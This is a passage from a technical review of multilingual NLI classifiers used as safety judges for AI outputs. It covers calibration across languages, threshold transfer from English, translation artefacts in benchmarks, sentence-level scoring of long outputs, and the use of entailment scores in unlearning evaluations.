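| No correction | No | 13.3 | 19.1 | 12.3 | 45.2 |
| English temperature | No | 6.7 | 11.8 | 6.3 | 37.3 |
| Label smoothing | No | 6.9 | 12.1 | 10.4 | 38.4 |
| Smoothing and English temperature | No | 4.9 | 9.4 | 6.7 | 30.5 |
| Temperature fitted in the language | Yes | 5.4 | 9.7 | 4.8 | 29.8 |
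| Smoothing and temperature fitted in the language | Yes | 4.1 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 23.2 |
| Few-shot tuning | Yes | 7.7 | 9.2 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Few-shot tuning and smoothing | Yes | 4.4 | 5.7 | 2.6 | 4.3 |

For XLM-R, English data alone reduced the average error from 13.3 to 4.9. Labelled data in each language reduced the average only slightly further, to 4.1, but it halved the error in the worst language, from 9.4 to 4.6. The worst-language error matters more than the average to a team that uses its judge in Swahili.

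mBERT's worst case was harder to fix. Even a temperature fitted on the language's own data left an ECE of 23 to 30 points, while few-shot tuning, which changes the model itself, reduced it to 4.3. Few-shot tuning also raised average accuracy, from 74.9% to 79.4% for XLM-R and from 56.7% to 60.6% for mBERT. Temperature scaling has no effect on accuracy.

Fitting a temperature doesn't require all 2,500 labelled examples, since about 500 were enough on XNLI. Developers can also fit one temperature on several languages together. In *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs*, Yang, Dan and colleagues (2023) did this for mBERT on a question-answering test. Average ECE fell from 16.4 to 6.3 points with a temperature fitted on 10,600 English examples, and to 5.9 with one fitted on 3,000 examples in seven languages.

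### What a new temperature does to a verdict

Suppose a judge's logits for an output are 4 for entailment, 1 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so P(entailment) is 54.6/58.3, or 0.94. At a temperature of 2, the logits become 2, 0.5 and 0, and P(entailment) falls to 7.4/10.0, or 0.74. Entailment is still the most probable label, but a judge that flags outputs when P(entailment) is 0.9 or above would no longer flag this one.

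A low threshold can produce the opposite result. If the logits are 0 for entailment, 4 for neutral and 1 for contradiction, the same temperature raises P(entailment) from 0.02 to 0.10. A team that flags everything above 0.05, to miss as few violations as possible, would then get more flags.

A team should fit the temperature first and then choose the threshold. If it chooses a separate threshold for each language on labelled data, it may not need a temperature at all. For a judge with two labels, setting the temperature to 2 and keeping the threshold at 0.9 is equivalent to leaving the scores alone and raising the threshold to 0.988. With three labels the equivalence is only approximate, because a new temperature can change which of two outputs has the higher entailment score. Temperature scaling is mainly useful because it can make scores mean roughly the same thing in every language, so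 that one threshold works for all of them.

Temperature scaling can correct confidence that is consistently too high or too low. It doesn't change which label scores highest, so it can't recover an entailment that the model labels as neutral or correct a model that predicts entailment too rarely outside English, as XLM-R did on XNLI. Correcting this underprediction requires a separate adjustment for each label, such as the bias term in vector scaling, a method described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026).

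A temperature may also stop working when the type of text changes. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) fitted temperatures for two emotion classifiers on the kind of text they were trained on, then tested them on another kind, where their ECE was still 10 and 12 points. XNLI consists of short translated sentences, so a temperature fitted on it could easily be wrong for a chatbot's long answers.

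### Calibration of larger models

Since 2023 most multilingual calibration studies have measured general language models, which matter here because some of them serve as prompted judges. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2025) tested eight model families on multiple-choice knowledge questions in 15 languages. LLaMA 3 had an ECE of 4.6 points in English and an average of 23.1 in the other languages. The gap was much smaller for Qwen3, whose pretraining text covers 119 languages (12.1 in English and 13.7 in the others), and Olmo 3 was slightly worse in English (28.7) than in the others (27.2).

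LLaMA 3 was underconfident outside English, while Aya, a model built for many languages, was overconfident in every language, including English. Using a single temperature for all languages lowered Aya's average ECE from 24.4 to 15.4 points but raised LLaMA 3's from 22.4 to 23.4. A single temperature shifts confidence in the same direction for every language, so it can't help much when languages need different corrections. Zhou and colleagues reduced the average to 4.3 for LLaMA 3 and 4.9 for Aya by reading probabilities from intermediate layers, chosen separately for each language, and then fitting a temperature for each language.

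Some of the overconfidence comes from instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tuned three models on data mainly in high-resource languages and tested them in 42 languages. In the worst case, Gemma 2 2B's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 5.1 to 31.7 points, while its accuracy rose only from 32.6% to 37.2%. In Yoruba, which was not in the tuning data, models became more confident without becoming more accurate. When tuned with label smoothing, Gemma had an ECE of 4.4 and almost the same accuracy.

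Label smoothing may not help every model. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested it on the larger Gemma 4 31B in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*. Overconfidence grew by 1.8 points from English to the other languages with smoothing and by 1.1 points without it, a difference small enough to be noise.

A prompted judge can express confidence in several ways, which differ considerably in calibration. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared them for 23 model variants in seven languages. On multiple-choice questions, the probability a model assigned to its answer was the best calibrated measure, and a percentage the model wrote out was the worst. Models were significantly better calibrated in English than in every other language except French, and language was still associated with calibration after controlling for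 accuracy.

This favours asking a prompted judge for a one-word verdict and reading off the probability of that word. The advantage probably depends on keeping the answer short. When models answered in free text, the average word probability had an ECE of 53.7 points, slightly worse than the 49.0 for hedges such as "probably".

### English thresholds in other languages

Two studies from November 2026 more closely resemble how a safety judge is used. Both test decision models, which are language models tuned to return a probability for each listed answer, and apply thresholds chosen in English to other languages.

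Du and colleagues tested 25 open decision models with 26 to 57 billion parameters in 14 languages. Outside English, accuracy fell by an average of 3.5 points, but confidence fell by only 1.8. The largest loss among the 19 test sets was 9.8 points, on the NLI set XNLI. For each model, Du and colleagues found the lowest confidence threshold at which 95% of the accepted English answers were correct. At the same threshold, an average of 92.6% of accepted answers were correct in the other languages. In Tamil, 90.0% were correct, so the error rate was double that in English.

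These figures combine many tasks, but Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) report XNLI separately in *XDecideBench*. They fitted a temperature on English data, then chose a threshold meant to allow a 5% error rate. On new English pairs, 2.3% to 5.1% of accepted answers were wrong, depending on the model. In German and French, which are close to English and plentiful online, the six models they could assess had error rates of 7.8% to 12.4%. Rates were higher in Hindi, Swahili, Thai and Urdu, where one small model averaged 22.4%.

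On MASSIVE, a test in which models choose among 60 possible intentions behind a user's request, the error rate stayed near 5% for most models, but fewer answers reached the threshold. For one model, Jev, 46.8% of answers reached it in English and only 10.8% in Swahili. A threshold set on English can therefore fail in other languages by letting through more errors or by leaving more cases undecided. Šuppa and Kopčan can't say whether the MASSIVE and XNLI results differ because of the task or because of how each dataset was translated. The XNLI result is more relevant to an entailment judge.

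Choosing a threshold for each language makes accepted answers more accurate. In the experiments by Du and colleagues, accuracy among accepted answers reached 93.7% with 50 labelled examples per language, 94.7% with 200 and 94.9% with 500. But the stricter thresholds left more answers undecided. Models accepted 85% of answers in English, 73% on average in the other languages and 60% in Tamil.

The loss occurs because confidence is also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one has the higher confidence 89.5% of the time in English and 85.3% in Tamil. No threshold or temperature can close that gap. A separate temperature for each language, fitted on the same 500 examples, reduced average ECE from 4.1 to 2.9 points. The English temperature overcorrected and left the models underconfident by 2.1 points, whereas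 it had helped considerably for XLM-R in 2022.

Teams often send a judge's least confident verdicts to human reviewers, and using a single confidence cut-off for all languages can send them far more cases in some languages than in others. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, tested a similar arrangement in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu, with a larger model in place of the reviewer. With one cut-off, the share of cases passed on differed between languages by up to 30 percentage points. Passing on the same share in every language removed the difference with little loss of overall accuracy.

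Most of the models in these threshold experiments are far larger than a typical entailment judge. Du and colleagues caution that smaller models may behave differently, but nothing in the results suggests that a small judge would do better with an English threshold. Guard models, which label text as safe or unsafe, can have the same problem when they use one threshold for every language.

### Translation in the measurements

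Most of these tests use translated text, so a high ECE in Hindi may be due as much to the translation as to Hindi itself. Wrong labels alone can make a judge look overconfident. Suppose a judge has a confidence of 0.95 on every pair and is right 95% of the time. If translation has made 10% of the official labels wrong, the judge will match only about 86% of them. Its ECE will then be about 9 points, even though its confidence matches its true accuracy. The problem could be much worse in Urdu, where Agrawal and colleagues found that far more than 10% of the labels were doubtful.

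To test the effect of translation, Du and colleagues had a language model retranslate XNLI pairs from English and compared the results with the original human translations. Accuracy rose from 81.2% to 87.1%, against 91.2% in English, and overconfidence fell. In Vietnamese, the loss relative to English shrank from 14.4 points to 5.0. Du and colleagues think the new translations are easier because they stay closer to the English. If so, the new translations may make a judge look better than it would on text that people wrote in Vietnamese. Either way, the calibration gap an evaluator measures for the same judge could be large or small depending on the translator.

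Results on natively written text are mixed, and none come from NLI. On Amazon product reviews, Ahuja and colleagues measured an ECE for XLM-R of 7.2 points in English and 9.7 on average in five other languages. This gap is smaller than on XNLI, but all five languages are high-resource. Yang and colleagues used TyDi QA, a set of questions written directly in nine languages, and found that the gap depended on which English data XLM-R was trained on. After training on SQuAD, a large English question-answering set, the model had an ECE of 14.1 points in English and 14.8 on average over all nine languages. After training on TyDi QA's own, smaller English portion, it had an ECE of 7.3 in English and 16.4 on average.

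### From ECE to a safety threshold

A judge can have a low ECE and still be too inaccurate to be useful. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, LLaMA 3 had a lower ECE in Yoruba (8.2 points) than in French (13.9 points), but it answered only 27.4% of the Yoruba questions correctly, compared with 51.3% in French. Its low confidence in Yoruba was appropriate, because its accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

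ECE also averages over all predictions, while a safety judge needs correct entailment scores near its threshold. Suppose a judge processes 10,000 outputs and passes 9,800 of them with perfectly calibrated confidence. It flags the other 200 with an average entailment probability of 0.70, but only 40 of them (20%) are violations, so four out of five flags are wrong. The gap between confidence and accuracy among the flagged outputs is 50 points. Because these outputs make up only 2% of the total, the judge's ECE is 1 point, which would usually count as excellent calibration.

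The share of violations matters as well. Entailment is the correct label for a third of XNLI's pairs, but perhaps for one in a hundred of an AI system's outputs. If nothing else changes, the odds that a flagged output is a real violation change in proportion:

new odds = old odds × (odds of a violation in use / odds of entailment on the test set)

If a model is well calibrated on XNLI, a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 in favor of entailment. A third of XNLI pairs are entailments, which is odds of 1 to 2, while 1% of outputs in use are violations, which is odds of 1 to 99. Adjusted for this difference in base rates, the odds for the same score are 4 × (1/99)/(1/2), or about 0.08, which is a probability of about 7.5%. The real figure is probably higher, because unrelated outputs should score close to zero. But a temperature fitted on XNLI doesn't correct for the difference in base rates,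 and violation rates may also differ between languages.

Developers usually calibrate entailment models against one official label per pair, even when readers disagree about it, so a score of 0.9 on a borderline output may not mean that 90% of readers would choose that label. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) compared models with the full spread of human labels in ChaosNLI, a set of English NLI pairs that many people labelled. The temperature that best matched the spread was about 2.2 to 3.5 times the one fitted on single labels. A judge with ordinary temperature scaling can therefore give a label a much higher probability than the share of readers who would choose it, especially for replies that assert a claim with a reservation.

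A more useful test for a safety team is to have native speakers label real outputs in each language whose entailment scores fall near the threshold, say between 0.3 and 0.95. Comparing the share of violations at similar scores shows whether a score means the same thing in Hindi as in English near the point where the verdict changes. With 100 labelled outputs in a band of scores, the measured share is accurate to within about 10 percentage points. Violations that score close to zero need a separate check with outputs known to state the claim, because a random sample of low-scoring outputs would contain hardly any violations.

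## Tests on text written by language models

XNLI's pairs are short sentences written by people, whereas a safety judge evaluates whole answers written by an AI system. Most research on NLI models and machine-written text comes from factuality checking, which tests whether an output agrees with a trusted source. Safety teams can borrow its methods but should interpret its results carefully, because the output is the hypothesis in factuality checking and the premise in safety judging.

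### Checking facts and finding claims

Fact checkers, like Ji and colleagues' medical system, use the language model's output as the hypothesis. In *HalluScan* (2026), the score is the probability that a passage of evidence entails a claim taken from the output. The NLI baseline in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) labels an answer a hallucination if the probability that the reference text entails it is below 0.5. A judge that looks for forbidden claims uses the output as the premise and the forbidden claim as the hypothesis.

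| | Fact checking | Finding a forbidden claim |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | Trusted source | AI system's output |
| Hypothesis | The output, or a statement from it | The forbidden claim |
| What triggers a flag | Low entailment | High entailment |
| Meaning of "neutral" | The source doesn't settle the statement | The output doesn't state the claim |
| Effect of an entailment score that is too low | False alarm | Missed violation |

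XLM-R predicted entailment too rarely on XNLI outside English. A fact checker with that bias would report too many hallucinations in Urdu, while a safety judge would report too few violations. If a study using an NLI score finds more hallucinations in Urdu than in English, part of the difference may come from the NLI model's bias.

The hypotheses also differ in length. A forbidden claim is usually one short statement, whereas a source entails a three-sentence summary only if it supports every detail. Forbidden claims should therefore be easier to judge, though they can still be hard to find in a long output.

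### Scoring long texts sentence by sentence

*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) starts from a failure on long text. Their NLI model gave a probability of 0.91 that a document entailed a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the document supported the third sentence. NLI models learn mostly from sentence pairs, so Laban and colleagues split both texts into sentences and scored every pairing of a document sentence with a summary sentence. The table shows the entailment probabilities for the same document and summary.

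| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Maximum | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The maximum in each column is the strongest support for that summary sentence anywhere in the document. The score for the whole summary is the average of these maxima, 0.67. Without the third sentence, the score would be 0.985.

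For a safety judge, the output takes the place of the document and the forbidden claim is the only column:

score(output, claim) = max over m of P(entailment | output sentence m, claim)

Here m runs over the sentences of the output. A judge that checks for several forbidden claims should keep a separate score for each, because averaging the scores would hide a single violation.

On six English sets of news summaries, the sentence-by-sentence method had a balanced accuracy of 72.1%. Balanced accuracy is the average of two percentages, the consistent summaries classified correctly and the inconsistent summaries classified correctly, so guessing gives 50%. A method that compared the whole document with the whole summary at once scored 61.3%, but it also used a different NLI model.

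A second experiment separates the effect of splitting documents into sentences from the effect of training data. With a model trained only on MultiNLI, balanced accuracy was 57.4% when the premise was the whole document and 70.3% when it was a single sentence, with one summary sentence as the hypothesis in both cases. For a model also trained on VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset, accuracy was 73.1% with the whole document and 72.1% with a single sentence. Only some judges therefore need the document to be split. The sentence-by-sentence method is also slower, processing 435 documents a minute compared with 6,200 for the whole-document model.

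If the judge takes the maximum score, one wrongly high score is enough to determine the result, and every extra sentence makes such an error more likely. Laban and colleagues trained a small additional layer that uses the full distribution of scores in each column, which raised balanced accuracy from 72.1% to 74.4%. They trained it on English news, so a team would have to check it again on chatbot answers in other languages.

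### What sentence splitting loses

Besides separating a false claim from its correction, splitting can hide violations in at least two ways:

- **A lost subject:** in "Aspirin lowers fever. It is safe for children with viral infections", the second sentence doesn't name the drug.
- **A claim spread over two sentences:** in "Many children catch viral infections in winter. Aspirin is safe for all of them", neither sentence entails the forbidden claim alone.

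These losses probably vary by language. Spanish and Japanese often leave out the subject, so the second sentence might not contain an "it" to alert a reader. Hindi traditionally ends sentences with a vertical bar, and Thai normally uses no mark. A splitter that looks for full stops could pass a whole Hindi or Thai paragraph to the judge as one sentence, while the judge would score the English version sentence by sentence.

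Two-sentence document blocks preserve more context than single sentences, and they worked at least as well in the experiments by Laban and colleagues. Those blocks didn't overlap, so they would still split a claim spread over sentences two and three. Overlapping blocks would fix this with roughly the same amount of computation as single sentences.

*HalluScan* has a language model rewrite the output as self-contained statements before the NLI model scores them, which should restore missing subjects. For a safety judge, though, the rewriting could remove the framing that makes an output harmless, for example by turning "One website says that aspirin is safe" into "Aspirin is safe". The rewriting model may also make more errors in some languages than in others, and an NLI benchmark wouldn't measure those errors.

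### Biographies in 19 languages

The broadest test of sentence-level NLI scores on machine-written text outside English is *Comparing Hallucination Detection Methods for Multilingual Generation* by Kang, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2024). They asked BLOOMZ-mt, an open multilingual model, for biographies of 500 people in 19 languages, with five responses per prompt. They discarded responses in the wrong language and compared the rest with the person's Wikipedia article. The judge was XLM-R large, trained on the nine XNLI languages among the 19. It averaged 85.4% accuracy on validation pairs in those nine languages.

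For each generated sentence, Kang and colleagues calculated four scores:

- **ENT:** the highest entailment probability from any sentence of the article.
- **CON:** the highest contradiction probability from any sentence of the article.
- **DIFF:** ENT minus CON.
- **UNV:** 1 minus the larger of ENT and CON, a measure of how far the article leaves the sentence unverified.

If the best-supporting sentence gives 0.2 for entailment and another gives 0.7 for contradiction, DIFF is −0.5 and UNV is 0.3.

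Two authors, one per language, then checked English and Chinese outputs against Wikipedia by hand. The paper lists 111 sentence-level examples, averaging 46 words and nearly five facts each, and 102 single-fact examples. The table gives the correlation of each score with the share of facts that the annotator found supported, which should be negative for CON.

| Score | Sentence level | Single fact |
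|---|---|---|
| ENT | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| DIFF | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| CON | 0.08 | −0.19 |
| mFACT, a classifier trained to detect unfaithful summaries | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Shared words (ROUGE-1 precision) | 0.21 | 0.19 |

Entailment is the most useful score, but a correlation of 0.49 still leaves about three quarters of the variation in human ratings unexplained. UNV, which is meant to measure unverifiable content, did worse. Its correlation with the share of facts that annotators couldn't verify was 0.28 at sentence level and 0.12 for single facts.

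Kang and colleagues conclude that NLI scores work at sentence level but struggle with single facts. This would be a problem for safety judges, whose hypotheses are usually single facts. The precision-recall curves support the conclusion. For finding factual examples, the area under the curve was 65 at sentence level, where guessing gives 11, and 68 for single facts, where guessing gives 52. Correlation also drops for single facts, but not in the English data alone, where ENT's correlation was 0.31 at sentence level and 0.33 for single facts. Both patterns are uncertain because there were only about a hundred examples per level.

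No one checked the judge against human labels in the other 17 languages: Bulgarian, Finnish, French, German, Hungarian, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Persian, Romanian, Russian, Spanish, Swedish, Thai, Ukrainian and Vietnamese. The evidence for these languages is indirect. Kang and colleagues also scored each biography against the model's other answers about the same person and correlated the result with the Wikipedia-based score. For ENT, the correlation was 0.56 in Chinese, 0.55 in English and 0.52 in French, but 0.16 in Russian, 0.09 in Finnish, 0.05 in Korean and zero in Romanian.

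They interpret this as a failure of NLI metrics in lower-resource languages, but the generated text may contribute as much as the judge. The average Ukrainian output was under six tokens long, and the average Hungarian output was under one. Among outputs for German prompts whose language could be detected, only 3% were in German. The judge's training languages included Russian, which suggests that lack of training data isn't the whole explanation. A high correlation would also be weak evidence that the judge is reliable, since the same judge produced both scores and could make the same error in each.

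Some of the average scores also don't fit their definitions. DIFF is defined as ENT minus CON, so CON should equal ENT minus DIFF. The reported German averages are 0.50 for ENT and −0.65 for DIFF, which implies a CON of 1.15, and the Swedish averages imply 1.19. A probability can't exceed 1, so the columns can't be averages over the same sentences under the stated formulas. This makes comparisons between these languages based on their average scores unreliable.

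Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024), in *Multilingual hallucination gaps*, ran a similar biography test in 19 languages. They rejected NLI, citing earlier evidence that it transfers poorly to summaries and is poor at locating errors. They instead used FActScore, in which a language model splits an answer into single facts and checks each against a source. English Wikipedia pages checked against themselves typically scored between 90% and 100%, although a perfect evaluator would always give 100%. They didn't run an NLI judge on the same outputs, so the study can't show which method is better.

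### High contradiction scores for unrelated text

CON may have done badly because NLI models can confuse contradictory text with unrelated text. In *Trustworthy RAG*, Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used bart-large-mnli, a popular English NLI model, to compare retrieved documents with generated answers. They observed that it gave both real contradictions and unrelated text a contradiction probability of about 0.99. They therefore based their factuality score on entailment alone.

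The paper mentions this in passing and doesn't report how often the problem occurs. The same model doesn't treat every unsupported sentence this way. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Historical Health Crisis Knowledge in Resource-Limited Settings* (2026) used it to compare 400 sentences written by language models with reference passages, and it labelled 61.5% neutral, 32.8% contradiction and 5.8% entailment. Neutral may have been more common because the passages were on the same subject as the sentences.

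A plausible cause is that the model was trained on MultiNLI, where by convention both sentences in a pair describe the same situation. This may also explain the shift from neutral to contradiction in the Hebrew experiments.

This could also explain a mismatch in the biographies. In English, the averages reported by Kang and colleagues imply a CON of 0.76, yet annotators found that only about 15% of facts in the combined English and Chinese sentence-level data contradicted Wikipedia. CON takes the highest contradiction score from any sentence in an article, and most of those sentences aren't about the fact being checked, so a single unrelated sentence with a high score is enough to make CON high. Kang and colleagues used a different model and didn't test this explanation.

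The confusion is harmless if a judge flags outputs on entailment alone, but it can cause errors when an evaluator also uses the contradiction score. For example, an evaluator that counts contradictions as rebuttals would record an AI system's answer about football as a correction of the aspirin myth.

How a model labels unrelated outputs also affects the rule that drops neutral and rescales the other two probabilities. The rule can wrongly flag an unrelated output that the model labels as neutral, but the output passes if the model gives 0.99 to contradiction, because the rescaled entailment score is then close to zero. The rule could therefore seem to work with an English model that labels unrelated outputs as contradictions and fail after a switch to a multilingual one that correctly labels them as neutral. Recording all three probabilities when testing the judge on unrelated outputs would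 show which label the model favors.

Giri and colleagues also found that style affects the scores. Answers that opened with phrases such as "Based on the provided context" got lower entailment scores even when they were correct, and the best threshold depended on which language model wrote the answer. In their test the answer was the hypothesis, so the effect may be smaller when the output is the premise. Teams that compare AI systems or languages should still check for it, because stock openings vary across systems and languages.

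### News summaries in 45 languages

Aharoni, Narayan and colleagues (2022), in *Multilingual Summarization with Factual Consistency Evaluation*, built a much larger judge from mT5-XXL, a multilingual model pretrained on 101 languages. They trained it on 162,000 English pairs and on XNLI's 37,000 development pairs in 15 languages. The judge has only two labels, entailed and not entailed, and it reads the whole article as the premise to keep the context that splitting the article would lose.

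On XNLI's test set, the judge's accuracy was 93.5% in English, 91.7% in Spanish, 88.7% in Hindi, 87.2% in Swahili and 86.3% in Urdu, with an overall average of 90.0%. These scores are higher than the three-label scores for other models partly because the task is easier. A judge that always answered "not entailed" would get 67%. The only test on generated text with published factuality labels was in English, where the judge did almost as well as an English-only model.

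Aharoni and colleagues then applied the judge to XLSum, a set of BBC articles and summaries in 45 languages. It labelled 60% of the English training summaries as entailed, 69% of the Japanese ones and 28% of the Punjabi ones. They note that the low rates may come from loosely written summaries or from errors by the judge. Without human labels for the same summaries, a low rate in Punjabi could have either cause.

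Aharoni and colleagues collected human ratings of system-written summaries in all 45 languages, using 100 articles per language and three raters per summary. Raters said whether the article supported everything in the summary. The judge's score had a correlation of 0.36 with their answers, while a model trained on such ratings reached 0.57. Both figures pool all the languages, so they don't show whether the judge is better in French than in Yoruba. The ratings are public, so someone could calculate the correlation for each language without collecting new labels.

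The averages suggest that the judge was too generous. For summaries by an ordinary summarisation model, it labelled 64% as entailed, while raters considered only 44% fully supported. If the rated sample is representative, at least 20 of every 64 entailment verdicts were wrong by the raters' standard:

share of entailment verdicts that were wrong ≥ (64 − 44) / 64 ≈ 31%

This is the opposite of XLM-R's bias on translated XNLI pairs, so an evaluator can't assume that a judge's bias on a benchmark will have the same direction on generated text. In claim detection, a judge that predicts entailment too readily would raise false alarms, although a single claim is probably harder to misjudge than a summary with one unsupported detail.

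### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer multilingual factuality tests rarely include an NLI judge. One exception, *SAUCE* (2026), evaluated summaries that GPT-4o wrote from speech after automatic transcription and translation. These steps introduced many errors, but SummaC scores showed no consistent pattern across languages, and FENICE, another NLI-based score, fell only slightly, especially in Spanish. *SAUCE* attributes this to NLI methods being built for tidy written text and failing on hesitations and overlapping speakers. But GPT-4o also wrote more generic summaries when its input was poor, and a vague summary can leave out a lot without stating anything false, so its faithfulness score needn't fall much.

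Recent English results give little evidence that NLI scores are reliable on longer, specialised text. *Faithful by Design* (2026) applied an NLI score to clinical trial summaries by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Average entailment was only 0.16 to 0.25, and the score's correlation with human faithfulness ratings was 0.30 on 51 pairs. The low scores could mean that the summaries are poorly grounded, but given the weak correlation, the judge may also be scoring valid paraphrases too low.

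Other multilingual projects have moved to purpose-trained detectors or prompted language models:

- Fine-tuned multilingual encoders did best in *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025), a test of locating hallucinated passages in 14 languages. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) trained detectors for 30 European languages.
- Language models that served as detectors did best in English and worst in Hindi when Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Halluverse-M^3*, compared English, Arabic, Hindi and Turkish.
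- In six Indian languages, language models agreed most closely with human ratings among the 29 metrics tested by Kulkarni, Yari and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization*. None of the metrics was a standard NLI classifier.

*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of detector on question answering in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Detection accuracy usually fell much less than the accuracy of the answers. However, a detector trained only on English did poorly in other languages, and adding training data in those languages largely closed the gap. That detector reads a model's internal activity instead of comparing two texts, so the result suggests only indirectly that NLI judges may also have trouble with zero-shot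 transfer.

### Hate speech in five languages

Hate speech detection can use the premise and hypothesis in the same roles as a safety judge, although people wrote the texts tested here. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Natural Language Inference for Hate Speech Detection*, Goldzycher, Preisig and colleagues (2023) used a post as the premise and "This text is hate speech" as the hypothesis. They tested this setup on tweets and on constructed posts from HateCheck, in Arabic, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. For multilingual NLI training, they mixed XNLI's languages, so a Spanish premise might be paired with an Arabic hypothesis.

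They compared this NLI training with ordinary fine-tuning on English hate speech, each followed by training on 0, 20, 200 or 2,000 labelled examples in the target language. Adding NLI training usually worked better than using the target-language examples alone, and it also helped in Italian and Portuguese, which aren't in XNLI. But fine-tuning the multilingual model on English hate speech did better than NLI training at every number of target-language examples in Arabic, Hindi and Spanish, the languages used for the direct comparison.

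Training on English hate speech data improved scores substantially when target-language examples were scarce. With 20 Spanish examples, the multilingual model had a macro-F1 of 0.40 on Spanish tweets without the English data and 0.66 with a set of adversarial English posts. With 2,000 Spanish examples, the scores were 0.82 and 0.83. Combining NLI training with English hate speech data brought small gains when there were 0 or 20 target-language examples, and none when there were more.

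Goldzycher and colleagues also added hypotheses to catch known errors, such as flagging posts that quote hate speech to condemn it. The added hypotheses clearly helped on HateCheck in several settings but mostly made results worse on tweets. They designed the method by analysing errors on the English HateCheck, so some of the improvement there was to be expected. A safety team that repairs its judge after studying constructed outputs should test the repair on real outputs.

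An ordinary classifier is the better choice for a broad category with plenty of English training data. Goldzycher and colleagues recommend NLI training where such data is scarce, such as for hate speech against a particular group. Data on forbidden claims is usually extremely scarce, since a team that adds a claim about a new drug to its list won't have thousands of labelled outputs about it in any language.

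## Use in safety evaluations, beside prompted judges and guard models

Tests of machine unlearning are the safety evaluations most similar to checking AI outputs for forbidden claims. Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer gives certain information, such as a person's private details or knowledge useful for making weapons. Retraining without that information would cost too much, so developers fine-tune the trained model and then ask it about the removed facts. Each correct answer is a forbidden claim, and the evaluator checks whether the model still states it.

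### The entailment score

Yuan and colleagues introduced an entailment score to evaluate unlearning. It is the share of outputs that entail the correct answer, and it should be low for facts the model was meant to forget and high for facts it was meant to keep. Most earlier studies relied on ROUGE, which counts words the output shares with the correct answer. Using TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, Yuan and colleagues show that a wrong answer can still share most of those words. Asked for the name of an author born in Kuwait City on a given date, one unlearned model repeated the place and date but gave the wrong name. Even a model that had never seen the facts to be forgotten had an average ROUGE score of 0.41 on them.

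If a judge predicts entailment too rarely outside English, as XLM-R did on XNLI, unlearning will look more successful in those languages than it is.

### An English check with three judges

In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) tested how much the entailment score depends on the judge. They applied twelve unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model, to remove hazardous biological knowledge, then scored its answers with a base NLI model, a larger NLI model and GPT-4o-mini as a prompted judge. The table shows results for the original model and five of the methods.

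| Model | Base NLI | Large NLI | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| ELM, which trains the model to answer like a novice | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| DPO, which trains it to prefer refusals | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| RMU, which disrupts its internal representations | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| IDK+AP, which trains it to say it doesn't know | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| NPO, which pushes it away from its old answers | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

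All three judges ranked the twelve methods in the same order, apart from ties. They also roughly agreed on how much each method lowered the score. RMU cut it by 77% with the base NLI model as judge and by 81% with GPT-4o-mini. A small NLI model would have worked as well as the prompted judge for choosing between unlearning methods in English.

The scores themselves agree less well. The base NLI score is 8 points higher than GPT-4o-mini's on the original model, but 1 point lower on DPO and IDK+AP. The difference between the judges depends on the kind of output, so an evaluator can't measure it once and subtract it everywhere. Fan and colleagues had no human labels for these answers, so the table doesn't show which judge was closer to the truth. They point out that agreement between judges doesn't prove the score is free of error.

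Judges with similar totals can also disagree about individual answers. Two judges with scores of 0.70 and 0.62 might differ on as few as 8% of the answers or as many as 68%. A safety team that acts on single flags needs to know the actual rate of disagreement.

Some of the agreement was easy to achieve. In the example Fan and colleagues print, the NPO model's reply is one meaningless string repeated, which any judge would reject, and the original model's answer is the correct option word for word. Four methods other than NPO scored 0.00 with all three judges. Fan and colleagues also put two sample answers in each prompt to keep replies short, so the judges rarely had to find a fact in a long or loosely worded text.

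### Unlearning in five languages

The multilingual counterpart is the study by Xiang and colleagues, who translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish and scored every answer with xlm-roberta-large-xnli, a public NLI classifier. They combined entailment in both directions with penalties for neutral and contradiction. The penalties push the scores of refusals and invented answers towards zero, which suits unlearning, but they also exaggerate differences in confidence. If the entailment probability is p in both directions and neutral takes the rest, the combined score is p × p:

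- p = 0.9 gives a score of 0.81.
- p = 0.8 gives a score of 0.64.

A judge slightly less confident about correct Turkish answers than about correct English ones would show a much larger gap between the languages in its reported results than in its probabilities.

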